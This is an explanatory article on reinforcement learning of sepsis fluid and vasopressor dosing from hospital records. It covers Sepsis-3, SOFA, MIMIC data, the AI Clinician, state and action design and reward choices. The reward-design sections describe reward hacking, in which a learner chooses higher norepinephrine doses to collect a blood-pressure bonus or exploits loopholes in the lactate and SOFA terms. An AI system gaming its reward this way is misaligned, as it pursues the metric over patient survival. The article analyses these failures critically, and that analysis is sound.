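# Reinforcement learning of sepsis treatment from hospital records, and how reliable it is

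## Sepsis treatment as a series of decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to infection. The sickest patients need intensive care, where clinicians give them intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels) and adjust both many times over hours and days. Nobody knows the best doses, so since the mid-2010s researchers have tried to learn them from the records of past patients with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The best-known result is the AI Clinician of 2018. Such a program takes a patient's current measurements and returns a dose. It is hard to tell whether the dose is good, because researchers cannot simply try it on patients, and the records they use instead are irregular, have many gaps and are shaped throughout by the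 judgement of the clinicians who made them.

### Sepsis, septic shock and the SOFA score

The definition now in use comes from *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* by Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016). It emphasizes failing organs, whereas earlier definitions relied on signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast heart rate, which many hospital patients show without coming to harm. In practice, a patient with an infection has sepsis when the infection raises their SOFA score by 2 points or more, an increase associated with a hospital death rate above 10 percent.

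The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score grades six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24. Most of the grades depend on a measurement. For example, a creatinine level of 2.0 to 3.4 mg/dL, a sign of poorly working kidneys, adds 2 points. For circulation, a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) below 70 mm Hg adds 1 point, but the higher grades depend on treatment. Norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, adds 3 points at doses up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute and 4 points at higher doses. A doctor who raises the dose past 0.1 therefore raises the patient's score even if the patient hasn't got worse, which makes it harder to judge the treatment by the score. An updated version, SOFA-2, appeared in late 2025. *Development and Validation of the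 Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) adds current organ-support treatments and new thresholds. Research on learned sepsis treatment has mostly used the original score.

Septic shock is a more dangerous form of sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, patients have it if, despite adequate fluid, they need a vasopressor to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or more and their blood lactate, which rises when tissues are not functioning properly, is above 2 mmol/L. Singer and colleagues put hospital mortality in this group above 40 percent.

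*Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025), the latest worldwide count, estimates that there were 166 million cases of sepsis in 2021. It also estimates that sepsis played a part in 21.4 million deaths, whatever their underlying cause, which is close to a third of all deaths that year. The pandemic explains some of the total, since the estimate for 2019 was 128 million cases and 14.1 million deaths. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline for adults, gives much lower figures of about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Much of the gap is due to how sepsis is defined, as the GBD estimate includes more cases that were not labelled as sepsis but had both an infection and organ failure on record.

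### What fluids and vasopressors do

In septic shock, the blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure drops and the organs get too little blood. Clinicians raise blood pressure mainly by giving a crystalloid, a salt solution that refills the vessels and gives the heart more to pump, or a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the vessels. The vasopressor norepinephrine works mainly through alpha-1 receptors and has little effect on heart rate. Vasopressin works through different receptors, and clinicians often add it when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising.

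Too little fluid or vasopressor leaves the organs short of blood. Below a mean arterial pressure of roughly 60 mm Hg, blood flow to the organs falls as pressure falls. Too much fluid collects in the lungs and tissues, and Prescott and colleagues list longer mechanical ventilation, worsening kidney injury and more deaths among the dangers. They cite a randomised trial in Zambia in which patients on an early resuscitation protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, against 2.0 litres under usual care. In the protocol group, 48.1 percent of patients died in hospital, compared with 33 percent under usual care. Vasopressors also carry risks. When a trial compared a pressure target of 80 to 85 mm Hg with one of 65 to 70, deaths did not differ, but the patients with the higher target had more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

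An observational study of 612 American hospitals, also cited in the guideline, is consistent with the idea that patients can be given too little or too much fluid. Patients who received around 4 litres had a lower risk of dying than those who received around 1.6 or 6.1 litres. But clinicians chose those volumes, and patients who get 6 litres usually differ from those who get 4.

The right dose also changes over time. A patient whose heart pumps more blood after a litre of fluid at noon may gain nothing from another litre at four. To check whether more fluid would help, clinicians can raise the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart much as a small infusion would, and see whether the volume pumped per beat rises by 10 to 15 percent. They also repeat the lactate test every couple of hours and measure capillary refill time, which is how long a fingertip takes to regain its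 colour after being pressed. Refill time can change within ten minutes of a treatment. There is trial evidence for adjusting the dose according to such signs. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, whose main analysis covered 1,467 patients with septic shock, a personalised protocol that aimed at normal capillary refill did better than usual care, with a win ratio of 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.33). A win ratio compares patients pair by pair, here first on death, then on time on life support, then on length of stay, so the result is a gain on the combined outcome and does not by itself establish fewer deaths.

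### Why the best dose is uncertain

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) contain 129 statements and report the certainty of the evidence for each. The panel uses "recommend" for strong recommendations and "suggest" for conditional ones. Most of the statements on fluids and vasopressors are conditional.

| Decision | The panel's position | Certainty of evidence |
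|---|---|---|
| First fluid | Suggests at least 30 mL of crystalloid per kg in the first 3 hours | Low |
| When to start a vasopressor | Suggests fluid first, then a vasopressor if pressure stays low | Very low |
| Which vasopressor first | Recommends norepinephrine over dopamine or epinephrine | High for dopamine, low for epinephrine |
| Initial pressure target | Recommends 65 mm Hg over higher targets | Moderate |
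| Initial pressure target from age 65 | Suggests 60 to 65 mm Hg | Low |
| Further fluid if organs still lack blood | Suggests either a liberal or a restrictive strategy | Low |

Even the familiar 30 mL per kilogram rests on little evidence. The review *Fluids in sepsis* traces it to the average volume that patients in earlier trials had received before randomisation, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that no prospective study has compared different starting volumes. They treat 30 mL per kilogram as a minimum, whereas the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's guideline suggests "up to" that amount.

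Trials have tested how to treat patients after the first litres of fluid. CLOVERS assigned 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis to one of two strategies for 24 hours. According to *Molecular Phenotyping of Patients with Sepsis and Kidney Injury*, a later analysis of the trial's data, clinicians in the liberal group started with a recommended 2 litres and gave further boluses when set clinical signs appeared, with vasopressors as a rescue. In the restrictive group, they used vasopressors first and reserved fluids for signs of severe depletion. The restrictive group received about 2.1 litres less fluid, and death rates were nearly equal. By day 90, 14.0 percent of the restrictive group had died before discharge home, compared with 14.9 percent of the liberal group.

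Meyhoff and colleagues' CLASSIC trial, *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock* (2022), enrolled sicker patients, all in intensive care with septic shock. It assigned 770 to restricted fluid and 784 to standard fluid, according to HealthDay's *No Fewer Deaths Seen With Restricted IV Fluid for Septic Shock* (2022). The restricted group received a median of 1.8 litres in intensive care, and the standard group received 3.8 litres. At 90 days, 42.3 percent of the restricted group and 42.1 percent of the standard group had died. The guideline panel pooled four trials of this question, with 3,320 patients, and found a risk ratio for death of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10).

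That number may mean that the volume of fluid, within the range these trials covered, hardly matters. Or volume may matter a lot, but in opposite directions for different patients, so that the benefits and harms cancel in the average. A personalised dosing rule has much to gain only in the second case. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* provides some evidence for it, from the 196 CLOVERS patients whose kidneys were already failing before they got sepsis. Of those on restricted fluid, 21.7 percent died, compared with 39.4 percent of those on liberal fluid. The difference is large, but it is based on 61 deaths in a subgroup that the investigators examined after the trial was over, and such differences often fail to reappear.

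Trials also compare a few fixed strategies, whereas a clinician makes a new choice every hour. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, cite an estimate that only 9 percent of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials, and they argue for using large collections of patient records to help fill the gap. They found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019 that applied reinforcement learning in intensive care, 16 of them about drug dosing. Prescott and colleagues have since cited a reinforcement learning model in the guideline, though only for comparison. They report that panel members add vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The model favoured starting it at 0.20, while the clinicians in the same records had started it at 0.37.

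### One patient in the language of reinforcement learning

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg has septic shock from pneumonia. She has received her first 2.1 litres of fluid. Her mean arterial pressure is 58 mm Hg, her lactate is 4.1 mmol/L, she needs oxygen, and norepinephrine is running at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The doctor can give another half-litre of fluid, raise the norepinephrine, do both or wait.

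The patient's current condition, recorded as a list of numbers, is the *state*, s. What the doctor does is the *action*, a. Some hours later the patient is in a new state, s′, and the move from one state to the other is a *transition*. Nobody can predict the transition exactly, so the model uses a probability, P(s′ | s, a), for each state that might follow. The *reward*, r, is a number that scores how things went. The model's designers choose it, often giving zero during treatment and then, say, +100 if the patient survives and −100 if she dies. Together these make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the list of numbers has to contain everything about the patient's past that still matters.

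A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for every state. "Raise norepinephrine whenever pressure is under 65 after 30 mL per kilogram" is part of a policy, and in that sense so is any hospital protocol. The learner looks for a policy that makes the expected total of future rewards as large as possible:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and there is a decision every four hours, a reward of 100 for survival three days (18 decisions) away counts for 100 × 0.99¹⁸, or about 83.

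The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Computing it directly would mean following every possible course of her illness to the end. The Bellman equation avoids this by looking just one step ahead:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the first sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the second runs over all actions a′ that the policy might take there. In words: the value of a treatment now is what it brings at once, plus the discounted average value of wherever it leads. If the aim is the best possible policy and not the value of a given one, the average over next actions gives way to the best of them:

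Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

An algorithm can start with arbitrary Q-values, compute the right-hand side for every state and action, replace the old values with the results, and repeat. If γ is below 1, the values converge. The best policy is then to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Some made-up numbers show how this can change the choice of treatment. Suppose the final reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if she dies. Ignoring the discount, a state is then worth 60 if 80 percent of patients in it survive. A bolus takes the woman to such a state with probability 0.6, but otherwise the fluid ends up in her lungs and leaves her in a state worth 10. More norepinephrine takes her to the good state with probability only 0.5, but otherwise leaves her much as she is, in a state worth 30. Neither treatment brings an immediate reward, so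 with a discount of 0.99 the bolus is worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10) = 39.6 and the norepinephrine 0.99 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30) = 44.55. Norepinephrine is therefore the better choice, even though the bolus is more likely to get her to the good state in the next few hours.

Delayed effects like this are the main reason to use reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment. Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja, in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, describe a longer chain of effects. Giving fluid now makes fluid in the lungs more likely later, which can lead doctors to put the patient on a ventilator, which in turn affects sedation and how soon she can breathe on her own. A model that only predicted her next blood pressure would miss most of these effects.

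The example gave the probabilities, but for real patients nobody knows them. A program can learn a board game without knowing the probabilities by playing millions of games and losing many of them. It cannot learn dosing that way, because patients would die. Almost all the work in intensive care therefore uses *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed set of past records with no new trials. Each recorded step contains a state, the action a clinician took, the reward and the next state, but not what would have happened under any other action.

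What an algorithm can learn from the records therefore depends on what clinicians did. The estimated probability that clinicians choose each treatment in a given state is called the *behaviour policy*. Suppose the records include 200 patients in states much like the woman's, and clinicians gave 120 of them only a bolus, only raised norepinephrine in 70, and did both in 10. The behaviour policy for those three choices is then 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The estimate for doing both is based on just ten patients. No clinician stopped norepinephrine, so there is no direct evidence about stopping it, and any value an algorithm assigns to that choice is extrapolation.

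### The hospital record as a stream of events

An electronic health record does not arrive as a neat sequence of states and actions. It is closer to a log, in which each entry has a patient, a time, an item and a value. The woman's first hours might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:04 | Mean arterial pressure 58 mm Hg |
| 22:10 | Norepinephrine running at 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| 22:15 | Nurse draws blood for a lactate test |
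| 22:51 | Laboratory reports lactate of 4.1 mmol/L |
| 23:00 to 23:30 | 500 mL of crystalloid |
| 00:20 | Norepinephrine raised to 0.12 µg/kg/min |
| 02:40 | Mean arterial pressure 67 mm Hg |

The entries come at irregular times and are of different kinds. A pressure reading applies to an instant, and an infusion to a stretch of time. The lactate value describes her blood at one moment, but the doctor could not know it until 36 minutes later. Real logs can also have late documentation, inconsistent units, false readings from devices, and medication records without exact times or changes of infusion rate, as Sabounchi and colleagues mention. The gaps in medication records are a particular problem here because the infusion rate is the action the program is supposed to learn.

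Most of the research uses versions of one database, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which holds de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers can use it after completing a short training course and signing a data use agreement. Liu and colleagues count some 43,000 intensive-care patients in the third version, MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012. MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, so the two overlap. To protect patients, the database's makers shift each person's dates by a random amount but keep the order of events and the time between them. All the care in MIMIC-III predates Sepsis-3, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, and a behaviour policy estimated from it describes how one teaching hospital treated sepsis in those years.

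The usual second source is the eICU Collaborative Research Database, which covers more than 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Researchers often use it to test whether a policy learned from Boston data performs well at other hospitals. It covers a much wider range of clinical practice, but some of its hospitals recorded infusions less completely than others, so its dose data are less reliable than its size might suggest.

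## Choosing the patients, states, treatments and goal

Before training an algorithm, designers must decide which patients count as septic, what information describes a patient's state, which treatments the algorithm can choose from and what to reward. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built the AI Clinician from American intensive-care records and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Much later work adopted its design choices. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes sepsis as a recurring benchmark for the field.

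### The AI Clinician's design

Komorowski and colleagues built the model from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions from the eICU Research Institute Database, a much larger database from which the public eICU collection was drawn. They excluded intensive-care units with sparse records of drugs and fluids, which left 128 units in the test data.

The researchers turned the Sepsis-3 criteria into a rule that a computer can apply to old records. A patient counted as having a suspected infection if clinicians took a body fluid sample for culture within 24 hours after prescribing antibiotics, or prescribed antibiotics within 72 hours after taking the sample. Patients with a suspected infection and a SOFA score of 2 or more met the definition of sepsis. Onset was the time of the prescription or the sample, whichever came first. In MIMIC-III, the model used data from up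 to 24 hours before onset until 48 hours after it.

For each patient they extracted 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the fluids and vasopressors already received, and summarised them in four-hour windows. Each patient's record became at most 18 rows of 48 numbers. They then sorted the rows into 750 groups with k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the rows, assigns each row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until little changes. Each group became one state, and two further states, death and discharge, ended the record.

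Each action combined the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given in a window. Fluid and vasopressors each had five levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses clinicians had given, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 actions. Doses of vasopressors other than norepinephrine were converted to their norepinephrine equivalent.

| Level | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Fluid (mL in 4 hours) |
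|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 0.08 | 1 to 50 |
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 50 to 180 |
| 4 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 180 to 530 |
| 5 | Above 0.45 | Above 530 |

The hypothetical 68-year-old woman received 500 mL of fluid between 22:00 and 02:00, and her norepinephrine dose peaked at 0.12. The action for that window was therefore vasopressor level 3 with fluid level 4.

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If clinicians took a certain action 40 times in a certain state, and 10 of those patients were in state 87 four hours later, the estimated probability of moving to state 87 is 0.25. The researchers discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program could choose only among treatments clinicians had given fairly often. Even so, they had little data for each combination of state and action. The 750 states and 25 actions make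 18,750 combinations, and the 13,666 admissions in the training set could supply at most about 246,000 windows, or 13 per combination on average. Clinicians favour a few actions, so many combinations had far fewer.

The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. There were no intermediate rewards, and the discount factor was 0.99. Policy iteration then found the best policy for this model. It starts with a random policy, uses the Bellman equation to compute the value of every state under that policy, and switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value. It repeats the last two steps until no state's action changes.

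Because clustering depends partly on chance, Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models, each from a different random 80 percent of the MIMIC-III patients. They kept the model whose estimated value on the remaining patients had the highest lower confidence bound.

### What the AI Clinician recommended

On average, the policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians did. Patients in the test database received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, and would have received them 30 percent of the time under the policy. Clinicians' vasopressor doses were very close to the recommended ones 58 percent of the time, and their fluid doses 36 percent of the time. Since patients received no vasopressors 83 percent of the time, most of the agreement on vasopressors must have been on giving none. Where the vasopressor doses differed, clinicians had given less than the policy advised in 75 percent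 of cases. Among patients who got less than advised, the median shortfall was 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, more than twice the dose the woman was on at first.

The result that drew the most attention was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. It rose the further the doses departed from them, in either direction and for both drugs. Good recommendations would produce this pattern, but the comparison can't show that they were good. A policy restricted to common treatments tends to recommend ordinary doses, so the same pattern would appear if patients with an ordinary course got those doses and patients who were deteriorating rapidly got unusual ones.

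Komorowski and colleagues also estimated the policy's value on the reward scale, at 84.5 compared with 56.9 for clinicians' care. A patient who survives after a full record of 18 windows receives a discounted reward of 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3, so for records of that length an average of 84.5 would mean that almost no patients died. Since 16.4 percent of the patients in this group died in hospital, such a high estimate is a reason to suspect the estimator.

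### Which patients, and from when

Later studies mostly kept Sepsis-3 but changed the other inclusion criteria, which greatly affected which patients remained. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, kept 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV after excluding hospital stays under 24 hours and records with more than 60 percent of the data missing. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, kept 25,370 stays from the same database, allowing stays as short as 12 hours but requiring a discharge summary. Two sepsis treatment policies may therefore be learned from rather different patients. A minimum stay also excludes the patients who died or recovered fastest, for whom the first hours of treatment may have mattered most.

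For the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues left out patients whose treatment doctors had apparently withdrawn as futile. In these patients' records, death follows stopping the vasopressor, so an algorithm would wrongly learn that stopping the drug was harmful. The researchers excluded anyone who had been on vasopressors, was off them at the end of the data and died within 24 hours. But some of these patients may have died because a doctor stopped the drug too early, and excluding them would make stopping look safer than it was.

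They also assumed that every patient had a SOFA score of zero before the infection, as did *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). A patient with long-standing kidney disease and a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL scores 2 points even without an infection, so under this assumption that patient is counted as septic after only antibiotics and a culture. In the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III cohort, 18.1 percent of patients had chronic kidney disease.

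Studies also differ in which part of a patient's stay they use. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, used the first 72 hours in intensive care. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) used the first 72 hours of admission. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, dated onset to the day the SOFA score rose and followed patients until discharge or death.

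Suppose the woman had blood cultures taken in the emergency department at 19:00, received her first 2.1 litres of fluid there and reached intensive care at 22:00. By the AI Clinician's rule, her sepsis began at 19:00, so the 2.1 litres count as treatment after onset if the database recorded them. If the data instead start at 22:00, her treatment appears to begin with half a litre and a low dose of norepinephrine. A program trained on such records links patients' outcomes to small volumes of fluid when the patients had already received large ones.

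### Clusters or continuous states

The policy has to give every patient in a cluster the same dose. Two patients with mean arterial pressures of 58 and 64 can end up in the same cluster if their other 47 measurements are similar. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), a year before the AI Clinician appeared. They fed 47 measurements directly into a neural network that returned 25 Q-values, one for each action on the same kind of grid.

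For each recorded step, training moves the network's Q-value for the clinician's action closer to the value that the Bellman equation gives. Raghu and colleagues used a *dueling double deep Q-network*. In this design, one network picks the best next action and a second one scores it, because a network that does both tends to overestimate Q-values. The design also adds two parts to get the Q-value, one for how well off the patient is and one for how much the action helps, so that drugs don't look effective just because the patient was about to go home. In a second version, an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it) first compressed the measurements.

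The reward was +15 for leaving hospital alive and −15 for dying there. Raghu and colleagues estimated mortality at 13.9 percent under the clinicians' policy, 12.8 percent under the plain network's and 11.2 percent under the autoencoder version's. The abstract gives a reduction of up to 3.6 percentage points, but the central estimates for the clinicians and the autoencoder version differ by 2.7. The 3.6 figure is the difference between the top of the clinicians' error margin and the bottom of the autoencoder version's.

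The two models gave conflicting advice about vasopressors, although both were trained on MIMIC-III with nearly the same variables, the same windows and grid, and two authors in common. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors far more often than clinicians did. Raghu and colleagues found that their networks recommended them sparingly, and took this as a sign that the policies were sensible. At least one of these policies is wrong about vasopressors for many patients, yet both were estimated to outperform clinicians.

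Omitting a variable from the state can matter more than whether the state is continuous. Lu and colleagues trained networks on data from 7,956 patients, with and without past treatments in the state. Without them, recommended dosing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 for fluids, and the network advised some vasopressor at every time point. This is probably because the harm from these treatments builds up, and a network with no record of the four litres of fluid already given can't learn that the fifth is dangerous. The AI Clinician's variables included past doses, but according to Lu and colleagues, the three earlier deep Q-network studies of sepsis all left them out.

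Other changes to the state make less difference. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* compares policies trained on different sets of variables, including one without laboratory values and one with mainly cardiorespiratory measurements. Clinicians gave neither drug about 25 percent of the time, and every learned policy did so less often.

### Dose levels, exact doses and other drugs

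Quartiles put roughly equal numbers of doses into each level, which helps the estimates, but the boundaries reflect one hospital's habits and have no medical meaning. The problem is worst in the top fluid level, which starts at 530 mL in four hours. It includes both a patient who got 600 mL and one who got the guideline's 30 mL per kilogram, which for the woman is 2.1 litres. The AI Clinician can't determine which dose is better, although this is one of the main open questions about fluids. Its advice also looks more exact to the doctor than what the model has learned, because it is presented as the median dose of the level.

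Designers can instead set the boundaries by clinical ranges. Bologheanu and colleagues did this for corticosteroids, drugs that dampen inflammation and can speed recovery from shock. They converted each day's total dose to its hydrocortisone equivalent and used five levels: none, 1 to 100 mg, 101 to 200 mg, 201 to 300 mg, and more than 300 mg. Doctors can recognise these amounts, and they mean the same in any hospital, but some levels may have few patients.

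Bologheanu and colleagues trained their model on 3,051 admissions in Amsterdam, with death in intensive care as the outcome. In the test set, it recommended withholding corticosteroids on 62 percent of patient-days, while physicians had withheld them on 52 percent. On days when the physician's decision matched the model's recommendation, 22.4 percent of the patients eventually died, against 28.3 percent on days when it didn't. The breakdown for the matching days is inconsistent with the 22.4 percent figure, because it gives mortality as 25.9 percent when the drug was withheld and 33.0 percent when it was given, and no average of those two numbers can be 22.4. Bologheanu and colleagues also warn that doctors reserve corticosteroids for sicker patients, which biases a model towards recommending none.

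A third option is to replace the dose levels with continuous doses. Wang and colleagues did this for fluid and for three groups of vasopressors: norepinephrine with phenylephrine, vasopressin with angiotensin II, and epinephrine with dopamine and dobutamine. Their model also chooses whether to give hydrocortisone. Because the vasopressors are grouped, it can recommend adding vasopressin to norepinephrine, which the AI Clinician cannot do because it combines all vasopressors into a single dose. Wang and colleagues report that their model recommended about as much fluid as clinicians gave, larger doses from the first two vasopressor groups and smaller doses from the third. In *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the AI Clinician's core algorithm with one that also outputs continuous doses.

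Continuous doses make the number of possible actions infinite, and no patient in the records received most of them. The AI Clinician could count how often each treatment had occurred and rule out the rare ones. Wang and colleagues needed an additional network that imitates clinicians' doses, and they let the policy differ from that network's proposals only by a limited amount.

Researchers have also studied other treatment decisions. *TECM* (2025) deals with heparin, which prevents blood clots, in surgical patients with sepsis, and the model that the 2026 guideline cites addresses when to start vasopressin. Narrower questions like these need less data, but the answers hold only as long as the rest of the patient's care stays similar.

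### Rewarding survival

Nobody disputes the aim of a reward based only on survival, but researchers must still decide when to measure it. Komorowski and colleagues used survival at 90 days where they could. Raghu and colleagues preferred to count deaths in hospital, because too much can happen to a patient in three months that the records don't show. Xu and colleagues counted only deaths in intensive care, because they think a program should be judged only on what it controls. They argue that a program penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake.

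The period over which deaths are counted makes a large difference to the reward. In the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III cohort, 7.4 percent of patients died in intensive care, 11.3 percent in hospital and 18.9 percent within 90 days. About three in five of the patients who died within 90 days had left intensive care alive, so a reward based only on deaths in intensive care would count their treatment as a success. Some of these later deaths had nothing to do with fluids or vasopressors, but others may have resulted from kidney or lung damage caused by the treatment.

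The other difficulty is dividing credit for one final reward among up to 18 decisions. If the woman survives, we can tell whether the bolus at 23:00 or the norepinephrine at 00:20 was responsible only by comparing many similar patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that a reward for survival alone is simple and hard to get wrong, but algorithms need more data to learn from it and estimates of a policy's value vary more.

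### Rewarding progress along the way

The usual remedy is to add smaller rewards during treatment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues kept ±15 at the end and added, for each step,

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and flattens out for large changes, so one lactate result cannot add or subtract more than 2 points. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still uses the formula with the same coefficients, and adds a penalty of 10 for breaking treatment guidelines.

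The coefficients give lactate much more weight than the SOFA organ-failure score. A fall in lactate of 1 mmol/L adds 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52 points, to the reward, while a 1-point fall in SOFA adds 0.125. The fall in lactate therefore counts about as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the whole scale. Wang and colleagues used the same measures but gave changes in SOFA eight times as much weight. Xu and colleagues call the choice of such weights largely ad hoc, which seems fair.

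The flattening also lets the total reward rise when lactate has not improved overall. Suppose lactate jumps by 4 in one window and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump loses 2.0 points and the four falls earn 6.1, so the patient ends with the same lactate she started with and a net gain of 4.1 points (ignoring the discount and the SOFA terms). No doctor would try to do this, but an algorithm that maximises the total would not be penalised for it.

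A simpler reward shows how far such a bonus can steer a policy away from maximizing survival. It gives +1 for every four-hour window in which mean arterial pressure is between 70 and 80 mm Hg, and at the end +15 for survival or −15 for death. For 72 hours, the woman can receive either enough norepinephrine to hold her pressure near 67 or a higher dose that holds it near 77. The example assumes that she has an 80 percent chance of survival under either plan and that any death comes after the 72 hours. The equal chances fit the trial of higher and lower pressure targets, in which deaths did not differ.

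- Near 67, she collects no bonus. The expected final reward is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 9.
- Near 77, the final reward is again worth 9, but she also collects 18 bonuses, for a total of 27.

The learner picks the higher dose, which improves only her blood pressure reading. It would keep picking that dose even if the extra norepinephrine did harm, until survival on it fell to 20 percent, where the two plans earn equal reward. With a final reward of ±100, the bonus distorts the choice less, but the learner would still pick the higher dose at any survival rate above 71 percent. Xu and colleagues use this kind of rule as their example of a reward that invites *reward hacking*, where a program earns the reward without achieving what its designers wanted.

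SOFA has the opposite bias because the score rises with the vasopressor dose, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges of its own reward. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the negative of the next SOFA score as the reward. With this reward, raising the woman's norepinephrine from 0.05 to 0.12 lowers the reward by one point in every window. Stopping it instead raises the reward by two points, even if her pressure stays at 58, because SOFA assigns more points to the drug than to low pressure. Damage to her other organs would soon lower the reward, but the learner has to discover that from the data, while the gain from stopping the drug is immediate.

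SOFA changes in steps. Platelet counts of 102 and 149 both score 1, but 99 scores 2, so *TECM* smooths SOFA into a continuous score. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) takes lactate out of the reward and makes it a safety limit of 8.5 mmol/L. This closes the lactate loophole, because lowering lactate that is already within the limit earns no reward.

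*Potential-based shaping* gives the learner earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a score Φ(s) and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step. Over a whole record, these rewards cancel except for the first score, provided the final state scores zero, and the first score doesn't depend on the policy. In the pressure example, the woman would gain about a point on entering the range, gain almost nothing for staying in it, and lose the point at the end. Xu and colleagues object that the guarantee of an unchanged best policy is only as good as the final reward. If survival alone is too crude a goal, the extra rewards should change the policy. Xu and colleagues use the same form as the main reward, with no separate reward for survival, and subtract a penalty for each treatment.

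*Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) changes the objective by replacing the fixed discount factor γ with one that depends on the patient's state and the action. This requires changing only one line of a standard deep Q-learning program.

These choices change the treatment the program recommends. Lu and colleagues compared a reward for each step's change in the predicted risk of death with rewards based on survival time and the SOFA score at the end of the stay. The long-term rewards led the program to recommend high fluid doses more often, and in one setting it recommended the maximum dose 40 percent of the time. They also made the policy depend more on the random numbers used to start training. The data could not show which policy was best.

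### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning takes clinicians' decisions as given and looks for the reward that would make them sensible. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) applies it to vasopressor use in sepsis, to find out what clinicians are trying to achieve and whether that matches their stated goals.

In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used a decision-tree method to find measurements that predict death. It picked out the oxygen pressure in the blood and the prothrombin time, a measure of how slowly blood clots. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to weight these in the reward, along with familiar indicators such as SOFA, lactate and blood pressure. But treatment should not necessarily aim to correct a measurement just because it predicts death. A drug that corrects the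 clotting time may do nothing for the infection that disturbed it.

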